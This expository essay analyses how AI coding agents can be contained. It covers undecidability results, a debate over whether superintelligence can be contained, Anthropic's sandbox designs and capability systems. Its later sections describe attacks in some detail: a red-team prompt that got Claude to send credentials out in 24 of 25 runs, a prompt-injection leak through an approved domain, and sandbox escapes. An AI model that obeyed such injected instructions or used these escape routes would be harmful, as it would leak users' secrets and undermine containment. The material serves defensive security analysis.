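A content rule would be almost useless for a password file, since it would stop applying whenever somebody changed a password. Content rules make more sense for programs, particularly as an allowlist, which would refuse anything new or altered. That could work on a machine like Ranum's, with about 30 legitimate programs. But an agent that compiles code produces new programs all day, and any interpreter on the allowlist could still run a script that nobody had approved.

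## What the undecidability results prove

A more ambitious protection than any list so far would be a checker that reads each program before it runs and works out whether it will ever open the password file or delete the repository. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no such checker can be right about every program. These theorems don't prove that containment is impossible, though some people conclude that they do.

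### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, from a program's code and its input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Running the program gives the answer if it finishes, but a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the problem for every program and every input, and Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent result. A problem is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and gives the right yes-or-no answer, so the halting problem is undecidable.

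In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice extended this to any question about what a program computes, provided the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. For example, no algorithm can always tell whether a program accepts exactly one input, as a password checker should.

Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether a file contains a particular word, which a simple search can settle. Denylists on command text and checks on a syntax tree test for easily checked properties of this kind. But the developer wants to know what the program will do, and its text is only partial evidence of that.

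Some questions about behaviour are decidable too, if they have a time limit. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the example of whether a program finishes within 100 steps. A program can't read more than 100 symbols of input in that time, so a checker can try every input up to that length and run the program for 100 steps on each.

### From halting to forbidden operations

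Let F be a forbidden operation, such as opening the password file. Suppose somebody has a perfect checker C, which takes any program and determines whether it will ever perform F. Now take any program M with an input x, and build a new program W that does two things in order:

1. Run M on x inside a simulator, so that nothing M does affects the real machine.
2. Perform F.

W gets to the second step only if M finishes. Therefore

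W performs F ⟺ M halts on x

To find out whether M halts, we could build W and give it to C. We can build W mechanically for every M, so C would solve the halting problem. Since Turing proved that no program can do this, C can't exist.

Without the simulator, M might perform F itself and then run forever, so W would perform F even though M never halted.

For example, suppose M tests the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. A checker that classified the resulting W correctly would settle the conjecture, even though W is only a few lines long and ends with the forbidden operation written out explicitly.

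*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) applied the same kind of argument to security. Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Suppose D is a perfect virus detector. An attacker could write a program that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D classifies it as harmless. D is wrong in both cases, because the program spreads if D classifies it as harmless and does nothing if D classifies it as a virus.

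Cohen also considered detecting viruses by their behaviour, and pointed out that viruses use the same services as legitimate programs. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus under his definition. Coding agents raise the same difficulty, since deleting a folder may be necessary for one task and disastrous in another. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list further undecidable problems in the analysis of malicious software, including whether a program contains behaviour that occurs only in response to a particular trigger.

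### Three ways around the result

The proof rules out checkers that handle every program, always finish and never make a mistake, but it doesn't rule out checkers that lack one of these properties. Cohen suggested tolerating some false alarms and some missed viruses in order to catch many others. He noted that one can build a detector for any particular virus and write a virus that evades any particular detector. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, likewise writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends aiming for methods that work well in practice.

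A boundary must stop every harmful program but may also reject harmless ones, so a checker could apply default deny and reject every program that it can't show to be safe. To guarantee that programs finish, for instance, it could accept only those that finish within 100 steps. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a version called proof-carrying code, in which each program comes with a proof that it obeys the policy. The computer checks the proof before running the program. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the checker doesn't have to find the proof. For some policies, a compiler can produce it automatically. But few repositories contain proofs for their scripts, tests and packages, so a coding agent under this rule could run very little.

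Another way is to check each operation when the program attempts it. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a rule against writing to the first 512 cells of a disk, which hold the code that starts the computer. No algorithm can determine in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever write there, but a monitor can enforce the rule by checking the cell number before each write. Kernels and sandboxes protect files in much the same way. The disadvantage is that the monitor may stop the program partway through its work, and somebody may have to undo what it has already done.

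A developer can also restrict the language. If a language has no way to repeat something indefinitely, every program in it finishes. The filters that seccomp runs inside the Linux kernel always finish because they can jump forwards but not back. Cohen's example is a mail system whose users can only display files, which leaves a virus no way to spread. He added that this would certainly not suit a development environment, which is where a coding agent works. The restricted Python in n8n doesn't avoid the theorem this way, because Python is still a general-purpose language with some names removed.

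### What a monitor can enforce

Checking operations as they happen also has limits. Schneider worked them out for monitors that observe a single run of a program and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can base its decision only on what the program has done so far, not on what it would do later or would have done with different input.

Let p(σ) mean that a run σ is acceptable. Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce a policy only if it meets three conditions. The policy must judge each run separately, so that a program complies if p(σ) holds for each of its possible runs. A run that has gone wrong must stay wrong however it continues:

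¬p(τ) ⇒ ¬p(τσ) for every continuation σ

A run that violates the policy must also do so after a finite number of steps, so that there is a point at which to stop it. Computer scientists call a policy that meets these conditions a safety property.

"Never open the password file" is a safety property, but "the tests eventually finish" isn't, because an unfinished run might still finish. A monitor can't enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource, which a monitor can't enforce because time keeps passing even after it stops the program.

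Secrecy fails the first condition. Suppose a secret is either 0 or 1, and two programs read it and then send a message. One always sends "yes". The other sends "yes" if the secret is 1 and "no" if it is 0. When the secret is 1, a monitor records the same run for both programs, a read followed by "yes", but only the second program has leaked the secret. It counts as a leak because the second program would have sent "no" if the secret had been 0, and that isn't part of the run.

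A monitor can therefore stop a connection, but it can't enforce exactly the rule that nothing leaks. It has to enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example of a ban on sending messages after reading a file. In the failing-test example, that ban wouldn't hinder the agent if it covered only the password file, which the agent doesn't need, but if it covered every file, the agent couldn't download a package after reading the test.

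Even the stricter rule depends on a complete list. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that whoever writes the rule has to identify all of them. Garfinkel's team had the same difficulty finding every side effect of a Unix system call.

### Acting in time, and hiding the file

Schneider's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, even with a later requirement that the monitor's test be computable. Hamlen and colleagues show this with a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another. The policy is that no program uses the resource after its announcement.

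A monitor must be able to stop a violation in time as well as detect it. Suppose a program announces that it has finished with a resource, which a second program may then use. If the first program uses the resource again, the monitor can detect the violation, but by then the second program may be using it too. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine at the time of the announcement whether the first program would ever use the resource again, which is as hard as the halting problem. Similarly, when a monitor detects a password in a public repository, the password has already been exposed.

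The same paper also shows that changing a program before it runs can enforce some rules that no monitor can. For example, an administrator may want to hide a file's existence, so that every program behaves as it would if the file weren't there. A monitor can't enforce this, because it would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file. But the administrator can have each program rewritten so that the folder listings it requests omit the file. This prevents programs from reacting to the file and doesn't affect those that would have ignored it, so nobody has to determine which programs would have reacted.

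If a program doesn't need a secret for its work, the developer can withhold it. For example, a sandbox can leave the password file out of the agent's view of the disk. Secrecy is therefore hard to enforce only when the program needs the secret.

### Whether a permission can spread

Permissions can also combine in ways that nobody intended. In one of the Claude Code flaws described earlier, a sandboxed command created a link that an unsandboxed process followed, and together they wrote outside the workspace, which neither could have done alone. A useful program would examine a system's permissions and report whether any sequence of permitted steps could produce such a result.

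Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no program can decide, for every system, whether a right can leak. They represented permissions as a table with a row for each user or process, a column for each file or other object, and a set of rights in each cell. Commands change the table by checking that certain rights are present, then adding or deleting rights, or creating or destroying rows and columns. For example, a command might let a file's owner give somebody else the right to read it. A right can leak if some sequence of commands would put it in a cell that didn't contain it before.

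The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Harrison and colleagues represented each cell of the tape as a process that owns the process for the next cell, and recorded the symbol in the cell as a right that the process has over itself. They recorded the machine's current state in the same way. Each command performs one move of the machine. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine halts, so a perfect test for leaks would solve the halting problem.

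Harrison and colleagues wrote that the result "should not dampen the spirits" of people verifying operating systems, who would have to study individual systems or restricted types of system. They also proved that leaks are decidable if each command makes only one change to the table, though they considered this too restrictive to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the paper, one in its analysis of this restricted case, but the main theorem stands.

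Other researchers soon found a more useful restriction. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system whose security can be decided in time proportional to the system's size. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives such an algorithm for what is now called the take-grant model.

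The model is a network of users, programs and objects, joined by arrows that show who has which rights. It has a few fixed rules for passing on rights. A program with the "take" right over another can copy the other's rights, and a program with the "grant" right can give the other its own. Programs can create new objects without limit. In the simplest version, where everything in the network can act, a right can spread from one program to another if a chain of take and grant arrows connects them, whichever way the arrows point. An algorithm can find such a chain by following each arrow once, so a network twice as large takes about twice as long to check.

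The two results differ because Harrison and colleagues let a system's designer invent any commands, including ones that amount to a general-purpose computer, while take-grant doesn't. Someone designing permissions for coding agents can restrict the commands in the same way to keep the rules simple enough to analyse, which is one attraction of capability systems.

### Does computability rule out containing a superintelligence?

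*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) draws a much larger conclusion from the halting problem. It uses the reduction given above, with "harm humans" as the forbidden operation, to show that no algorithm can determine whether a program will harm humans when run on a given input. The researchers then assume that a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far surpasses the best human minds, could run any program on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that containing it is "incomputable".

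The conclusion depends on a definition of containment in which a machine is containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, "and allows it otherwise". Such a strategy would have to sort harmful actions from harmless ones perfectly, which is impossible. A machine locked in a room with no way to affect the outside wouldn't count as contained, because the lock would block its harmless actions too.

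Isolation doesn't require anyone to predict what the program will do. The proof itself relies on this when it treats the first step of the constructed program as harmless because "a Turing machine is isolated from the external world". Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, had used similar mathematics to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. After proving that virus detection is undecidable, Cohen concluded that isolation was the only policy known to be provably safe.

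Alfonseca and colleagues object that completely isolating a superintelligence would forfeit its benefits, and that even a narrow channel of communication might let it persuade someone to release it. These objections are serious, but they concern usefulness and human weakness, and computability theory doesn't strengthen them.

The 2021 version is also more cautious than the 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues). The later version describes "total containment" as impossible but allows for approximate solutions, whose error rate can be arbitrarily small though never zero.

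The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge argued in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that Rice's theorem applies to arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones and can write them to be predictable. An AI could also be built so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs as part of its work.

Particular programs can still be very hard to predict. The 2016 preprint mentions about 40 Turing machines with only five working states each. People believed these machines would never halt but hadn't proved it. Researchers settled the five-state case in 2024, after decades of work on programs far smaller than any test suite.

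CSER's second suggestion doesn't suit coding agents, whose job is to write and run new programs. Isolation suits them better because it works the same way whatever they write. But the developer eventually runs the agent's code in production, outside the sandbox, and at that point somebody has to judge whether it is safe. No checker can judge every program correctly, so the developer has to rely on tests, review and perhaps proofs for the most critical parts.

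### Real computers are finite

Strictly speaking, the halting problem is decidable for real computers, because they don't have the unlimited memory of a Turing machine. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. If it runs without outside input for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. A checker could run the program for that long and see whether it had stopped.

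For a program that uses one kilobyte of memory, or 8,192 bits, this could take

2⁸¹⁹² ≈ 10²⁴⁶⁶ steps

which is hopeless, and a coding agent's programs use millions of times more memory. They also receive input from the network, so the checker would have to consider every possible input as well. Harrison and colleagues found something similar for permissions. If a system can't create new users or objects, leaks are decidable, but the problem belongs to a class for which every known method can take impractically long.

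The objection is therefore correct, but it doesn't lead to a usable checker. It means that the obstacle for real machines is the amount of computation required, which developers can reduce by simplifying programs and permissions.

### Which failures the theorems explain

Undecidability explains one limit on command rules. If an agent may run an interpreter on code it has just written, no check of that code can always determine what it will do, and a longer denylist wouldn't change that. The developer can block the interpreter, accept only code that comes with some assurance about its behavior, or run the code behind an outside barrier that checks its operations.

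Most of the documented escapes had a simpler cause, an incomplete list. An automated search found the commands missing from the denylists that Chen and Lin collected, and the maintainers of vm2, Docker and n8n usually closed a gap soon after someone reported it. The omissions happened because the lists were long, the software kept changing and some dangerous operations were also useful, not because a theorem made them inevitable.

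No theorem supports Stinner's view that a sandbox inside CPython is impossible. Showing that such a sandbox has no gaps may well take more work than anyone will fund, but the question concerns one particular program, and people have answered such questions for large programs. CSER points out that researchers have proved that an operating system was correctly implemented.

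## Default-deny isolation in Claude Code and Claude Cowork

A sandbox doesn't need to predict what a program will do if the program can't reach anything it could harm. Anthropic runs agents' code this way in three products: the claude.ai chat service, Claude Code, and Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. In its 2026 account of the designs, Anthropic says it aims to cap the "blast radius", the damage an agent could do if every other safeguard failed. Better models make failures rarer, but the possible damage grows as people give agents more access. The account also describes several failures of the company's own designs.

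### How the isolation works

If the developer in the failing-test example turns on Claude Code's sandbox and the agent then starts the test suite, the limits described in Anthropic's documentation apply.

Claude Code gives the operating system a short list of folders that commands may write to. By default, these are the project folder and a temporary folder. The built-in sandboxing framework Seatbelt enforces the list on macOS, and bubblewrap enforces it on Linux. A write anywhere else fails, whichever program attempts it. Inside this sandbox, the deletion commands missing from Chen and Lin's lists could not delete a file outside the permitted folders.

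The command can also reach the internet only through a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox, so a program that doesn't use the proxy can't connect. The proxy has a list of approved hosts, which starts empty. If the tests need a package, the download tool sends its request to the proxy, which forwards it if the registry is on the list. Otherwise, the user or a classifier usually decides whether to allow it.

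Any process the command starts inherits the same limits, so the agent gains nothing by putting an operation in a script or compiling a new program.

Credentials can stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic says that when Claude Code runs in the cloud, the version-control program inside the sandbox has only a restricted credential. A proxy outside the sandbox checks each request, for instance to confirm that the agent is pushing to the branch it was given, then adds the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. On a developer's own machine, Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of a password. A proxy swaps in the real value on its way to an approved host, so a program that leaks the placeholder doesn't reveal the password. The swap requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. On macOS, Claude Code can't substitute a placeholder inside a credential file,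 so it blocks the whole file.

The file and network limits depend on each other. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out any key it can read. Without the file limit, it could alter something that runs outside the sandbox and get network access that way.

### Three designs

On claude.ai, the code runs in a container on Anthropic's servers and can't reach the user's computer. The container uses gVisor, software that handles most system calls itself instead of passing them to the server's kernel. The files last only for the session. Anthropic therefore mainly has to protect its own servers, and its customers from one another.

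Claude Code has to work on the developer's machine, so it uses the local sandbox. Anthropic assumes that Claude Code's users can read shell commands well enough to decide whether to allow an exception.

The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent on the user's computer inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. The virtual machine could access only the folder the user had chosen and a configuration folder. Credentials stayed in the keychain on the user's computer. Cowork can also mount a folder as read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them. Two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms sit outside its kernel, so they would still hold if the agent took full control of the system inside.

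| | claude.ai container | Claude Code sandbox | Cowork virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What code can read | Temporary files on a server | Nearly the whole computer by default | The mounted folders |
| What code can change | Temporary files on a server | The project and a temporary folder | The mounted folders, unless read-only |
| What the user must judge | Nothing | Shell commands | Nothing |
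| Start-up | A container | Very little | A full virtual machine |

Anthropic's comparison lists Claude Code's blast radius as the local workspace. This is accurate for damage to files but understates the risk of leaks, because a command can read far more than the workspace.

Anthropic soon moved Cowork's agent loop, the software that calls the model and determines the next action, out of the virtual machine because the product had been unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. The company says the change had little effect on security because the agent's code still ran inside the virtual machine. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the loop reads and writes files and fetches web pages directly from the host, under rules that the application enforces. For those actions, protection again depends on Anthropic's checks rather than the virtual machine.

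Most users no longer have this design. According to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), Cowork began running in the cloud by default in July 2026. On individual plans, only tasks that users started on their own computers before 6 October still run locally, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*. Each cloud session gets a new sandbox, which Anthropic destroys afterwards. The only tokens in the sandbox expire within hours, and its traffic goes through a proxy that code inside the sandbox can't reconfigure.

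### Why Claude Code is only partly default-deny

The sandbox denies writes and network access by default, but not reads, presumably because compilers and test runners need libraries and settings from so many places that a complete list of readable folders would be hard to write.

Anthropic warns that commands can therefore read credential files by default, and that Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect. In the failing-test example, the test suite could read the password file unless the developer had written a rule against it. That rule is a denylist entry, and each additional secret would need its own. A newer setting comes closer to default deny by stopping sandboxed commands from reading the home folder and other places that hold users' files, apart from the working folders and a few other exceptions.

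The sandbox also has a denylist inside the folders where it permits writing. The list blocks changes to files from which Claude Code, the shell, the version-control program and two families of code editor load settings or code. A command that changed one of these files might cause code to run later outside the sandbox. Anthropic knows which files its own product loads, so it can keep that part of the list complete. The rest of the list is open-ended because developers use many other programs that load settings from a project.

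Anthropic also offers the underlying software, called the sandbox runtime, as a separate package that can enclose all of Claude Code. On Linux, it builds its list of protected files when it starts, so the list doesn't cover a repository that the agent creates later. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* tells developers to review whatever an unattended run created.

### What runs outside the sandbox

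Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and on Windows it requires a Linux layer. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, the opposite of the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. An administrator can make Claude Code refuse to start instead. In a local Cowork session, commands don't run when the virtual machine is unavailable.

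Even when the sandbox is on, it doesn't cover Claude Code's own file and web tools. Hooks, plugin monitors and the local servers that connect the agent to other tools also run outside it, with the developer's full access.

Some shell commands can also run outside the sandbox. A developer can exclude commands that don't work inside it, and when the sandbox blocks a command, the agent can propose rerunning it outside. Depending on the mode, the user or a classifier decides whether to allow the retry, or Claude Code refuses it. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the retry runs without review. A rule that allows a command also approves its retry outside the sandbox. A developer who wrote the rule to avoid prompts may not realise this, and many users' rules are broad enough to cover an interpreter. Developers can turn off the retry.

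Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three vulnerabilities in which Claude Code processed a project's files before the user had agreed to trust the project. In the simplest case, the project's settings could start a program immediately. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for that agreement first.

To cover these gaps, a developer can run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime. Anthropic says the built-in sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended work.

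### Fewer prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, but does not describe how it made the comparison. The reduction is evidence that the sandbox makes Claude Code more convenient to use, but not that it contains the agent.

Fewer prompts could still improve safety indirectly by reducing approval fatigue. If a session that used to produce 50 prompts now produces eight, the user might pay more attention to each, though nobody seems to have tested this. The remaining prompts may also matter more, since many are requests to widen the sandbox or run something outside it.

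### The credential exercise

The February 2026 exercise is more direct evidence that isolation is necessary. A researcher on Anthropic's internal red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, sent an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. The message looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. Most of the prompt described routine setup, but it also included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The team ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

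All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often such attacks succeed in general. For that prompt, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 80% to 99.9%. Even a success rate of 80% would be far too high to rely on the model's caution as a barrier.

Anthropic argues that only limits on the environment would have worked. The instruction came from the user, so a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes would have found nothing unusual. The company adds that a human contractor would have done the same thing. But sending credentials to a stranger is suspicious no matter who asks for it, and a developer could tell a classifier to always block it. The classifier would still miss some cases, whereas a network limit doesn't depend on anyone recognising the request as harmful.

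Claude Code's default sandbox settings might not have been enough either. They would have let the command read the credentials. The proxy would have paused the connection to the unknown address, but in the ordinary manual mode Claude Code would then have asked the employee to approve it, and the employee already thought the task was legitimate. A stricter setting refuses any unlisted host without asking. That setting and a rule against reading the credential file would each have stopped this attack.

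### The leak through an approved domain

Cowork already had a list of approved hosts when an outside researcher found a way to get data past it. The list included the address of Anthropic's API, because Cowork has to contact the model to work. The API also lets customers upload files to their accounts.

In the researcher's demonstration, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's files. The proxy let the request through because the address was on the list.

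Let A be the set of approved hosts, let E(d) be everyone who could receive data sent to host d, and let O be the people who must not receive it. The proxy checked that

d ∈ A

but the user needed

E(d) ∩ O = ∅ for every d in A

E(d) for Anthropic's interface included anyone with an Anthropic account. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) explains that an approved domain "grants access to every function reachable through it". The modules on vm2 users' allowlists caused the same kind of problem.

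Anthropic couldn't remove the address from the list, so it restricted what a program could do there. A new proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts requests to the interface and passes only those that carry the session token Anthropic issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's request.

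This fix works well for one host, but any other site on a user's list where anyone can open an account and upload files has the same weakness. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that approving a broad domain such as GitHub's can let data out. Claude Code's proxy also relies on the hostname a program supplies, and by default it doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to reach a host that isn't on the list. A company that needs a stronger guarantee can replace this proxy with one that inspects the traffic.

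### Bugs and other escapes

Bugs in the enforcing software have caused other failures. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) describes one in Anthropic's sandbox runtime. If the policy didn't name any approved domains, the runtime failed to enforce the network limit properly, so code inside the sandbox could make requests the runtime should have blocked. An empty list should be the strictest setting, but it gave less protection than a list with one entry. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 0.0.16.

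Researchers reported three more failures in the second half of 2026. Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, describes July research by Pillar Security in which an agent never left its sandbox but wrote a file that a trusted program outside later acted on. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reports that researchers, also in July, used a Linux kernel flaw to escape from Cowork's local virtual machine to the Mac running it. The kernel's developers had fixed the flaw in mid-June, but people still running Cowork locally remained exposed. In October, Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a service for running untrusted code. The flaw could let data reach an unapproved server through an approved one, and Vercel was still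 working on a fix.

Anthropic concludes that custom components are the weak point. It writes that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines) have been dependable, while the proxy it built failed. That matches the company's own incidents, but standard components fail too. The July escape depended on a flaw in Linux. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that in October, Vercel's chief executive confirmed a previously unknown flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. The researcher who found it said it allowed a full escape from a virtual machine to its host. Cowork's local version uses Apple's and Microsoft's hypervisors, so the KVM flaw wouldn't have affected it directly.

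### How isolation fails differently from a denylist

A denylist that is missing an entry still works as written, so the gap is part of its design. The isolation failures had two other causes.

In some cases, somebody granted more than they realised. Approving access to Anthropic's interface also allowed access to every account there. Permission to write in a project folder also gave influence over any outside program that trusts the files in it. A program that misuses its own authority on somebody else's behalf is called a confused deputy. In other cases, such as the runtime's empty list and the kernel flaw, the policy was sound but the software enforcing it had a bug.

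These failures are easier to prevent or repair than gaps in a denylist. A developer with five approved hosts and two shared folders can consider what each one makes possible, but nobody can do that for every command on a Linux machine. When Anthropic fixed the runtime, everyone who installed the update got the fix, whereas whoever wrote each of Chen and Lin's 1,709 lists would have to find and add the missing entries separately.

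Bugs in the enforcing layer are also harder to find. Chen and Lin spent $25 on model fees to search all their lists for gaps. Vercel reportedly paid $50,000 for the KVM flaw, the most it had offered for a single report. The difference gives some idea of how much harder it is to get past a hypervisor than a list of commands, although a reward isn't the same as the cost of finding a flaw.

Isolation also has weaknesses. A missing grant soon causes an error, but an overly broad grant causes none, just like a missing denylist entry. The approved-domain leak produced no error, and a log would have shown only a successful request to a permitted address. A single bug can also remove a whole layer of protection. The enforcing layer is smaller than the set of programs an agent might run, but it can still be large. Claude Code's Linux sandbox relies on the host's entire kernel, which is one reason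 to run untrusted code in a virtual machine instead.

A sandbox also can't protect what the agent needs for its work, such as the project it is editing. Anthropic warns that any setup with network access can leak whatever the agent can read. The password file is therefore safest outside the sandbox, where a failure of the network filter can't expose it.

### What isolation costs

An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation described the overhead of Claude Code's sandbox as minimal, with some file operations slightly slower. A container takes time to start, and a virtual machine has to boot a whole operating system. Both also take more work to set up. Anthropic rates the effort as minimal for the local sandbox on a Mac, medium for a ready-made development container and high for a virtual machine. Cloud sessions need no setup, but they require a subscription.

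Broken tools are probably the bigger problem for developers. Anthropic lists Docker and a common file-watching program as incompatible with the sandbox. Most database drivers can't connect because they don't use the proxy. On a Mac, one of the usual ways of connecting to a code repository fails, and some cloud providers' tools may reject valid security certificates. Ordinary version-control operations can also fail if they need to replace a protected file.

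When the sandbox breaks a tool, the quickest fix is often to exclude that tool from the sandbox, which gives it the developer's full access. If the tool runs a file from the project, the agent can edit that file and so control what runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic therefore recommends granting access to the folder or host the tool needs where that is enough, and keeping exclusions narrow where it isn't. Developers are under pressure to weaken the sandbox each time a tool breaks, much as frequent permission prompts encourage people to stop reading them.

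Isolation also makes it harder for companies to monitor the agent. Many use endpoint detection and response software, which monitors employees' computers for signs of an attack. The isolation that confines Claude to Cowork's virtual machine also keeps this software out, so it can detect one process but not the activity inside it. Nor can it monitor cloud sessions, which don't run on the company's computers. Administrators can export a record of Cowork's activity, but Anthropic concedes that retrieving logs afterwards isn't the same as live monitoring, and it advises companies that depend on live monitoring to resolve this before they deploy Cowork.

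## Capability-based designs

A program inside Claude Code's sandbox can try to open any file or connect to any host, though the sandbox may block the attempt. In a capability-based design, the program receives the files and functions it needs and has no general way to refer to others. This suits small jobs with known inputs but is much harder to apply to a coding agent that has to build and test a whole project.

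### Hardy's compiler

The idea dates from 1966, when two computer scientists at MIT described a shared computer on which each computation had a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and specified what the computation could do with it. A program could refer to a segment only by its position in the list, so it couldn't refer to a segment that wasn't listed.

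Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the accident that convinced him capabilities were necessary. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own system folder so that it could keep a file there recording which language features people used. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The compiler's permission covered that file too, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

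Hardy considered having the compiler check the name first. It couldn't refuse every file in another folder, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse every file in the system folder either, because someone with access might want output there. A rule against the billing file alone would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone might have had to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The denylists that Chen and Lin collected have the same maintenance problem.

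Hardy blamed the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who started it and its own permission to write to the folder. The compiler had no way to specify which one to use for a particular write. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them, but some programs soon needed more than two. With capabilities, the compiler would have held one for the statistics file and received another from the user for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for that file to give the compiler.

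A coding agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It has the developer's authority, but a prompt injection may lead it to use that authority on behalf of whoever wrote the page it is reading.

### Why an allowlist entry isn't a capability

In a table of rights of the kind Harrison and colleagues studied, an access control list stores a column, meaning everyone who may use one file, and a capability list stores a row, meaning everything one program may use. Many people thought of the two as different ways to store the same table, but *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that this comparison leaves out how programs make requests and how permissions change.

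With an access list, a program names a file, and the system checks whether the program's account may use it. Knowing the name gives the program no right to the file, and the account's rights apply whether or not the program meant to use them. Miller and colleagues define ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a building without keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone permitted to enter. With capabilities, a program can't name a file it has no right to use.

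Access lists also tend to treat everything running under one account alike. Miller and colleagues knew of no implementation that treated each process separately. A developer's password manager and a script the agent wrote a minute ago therefore usually have the same rights. Anderson (2017) writes in *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques* that people often need finer control, for instance to share a single contact or let someone manage one calendar.

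### Summarising one file

Suppose a developer's account can read 40,000 files and change 30,000 of them, including 12 that contain secrets. The developer wants a script to summarise one log file and write one report.

| Arrangement | Files the script can read | Files it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Denylist covering the 12 secret files | 39,988 | 29,988 |
| Allowlist of one command, a summarising program | 40,000 | 30,000 |
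| One readable file and one writable file | 1 | 1 |

The denylist row assumes that the list covers every name for the 12 files and that the operating system enforces it. The command allowlist determines which program runs, but the agent chooses which file names to give that program, and even a harmless program can open any file the account can open.

To set up the last arrangement, a small launcher with the developer's authority opens the log for reading and the report for writing. It then starts the script with those two open files and removes the script's power to open more. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of course slides from UT Austin, describes a similar solution to the compiler's problem, in which a launcher opens the debugging file and passes the compiler its file descriptor. A process can't gain access to another file by guessing a descriptor's number.

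An allowlist with the same two paths would also let the script read one file and change another, but its checker would have to resolve every path the script requests correctly. Links, differences in letter case and race conditions have all caused such checkers to fail. A script that is given two open files never supplies a path, so there is no path to check. If the developer wants a different log summarised tomorrow, the launcher opens that one instead, and there is no old allowlist entry to remove.

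The script can still do some harm. It could copy a password from the log into the report, and hidden instructions in the log could make the summary false. But the script can't open the password file, and without a network connection it can't send the log to anyone.

### Passing access on and taking it back

Critics of capabilities claimed that nobody could control where they spread. Miller and colleagues answer with a rule that most capability systems follow. Write x → y if x holds a capability for y. For a to give b access to c, the system must already contain

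a → b and a → c

Suppose a has links to b and c, and gives b a link to c. The graph then also contains b → c, but all three were already connected through a. A transfer can therefore add a link within a connected group but can't join two separate groups. If no chain of links, followed in either direction, connects a script to the password file, no sequence of transfers can create one. The take-grant model relies on similar reasoning.

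The rule fails if programs can pass capabilities as ordinary data, for example by writing one into a shared file for another program to read. An influential 1984 criticism assumed they could. Miller and colleagues reply that nearly all capability systems keep capabilities separate from data.

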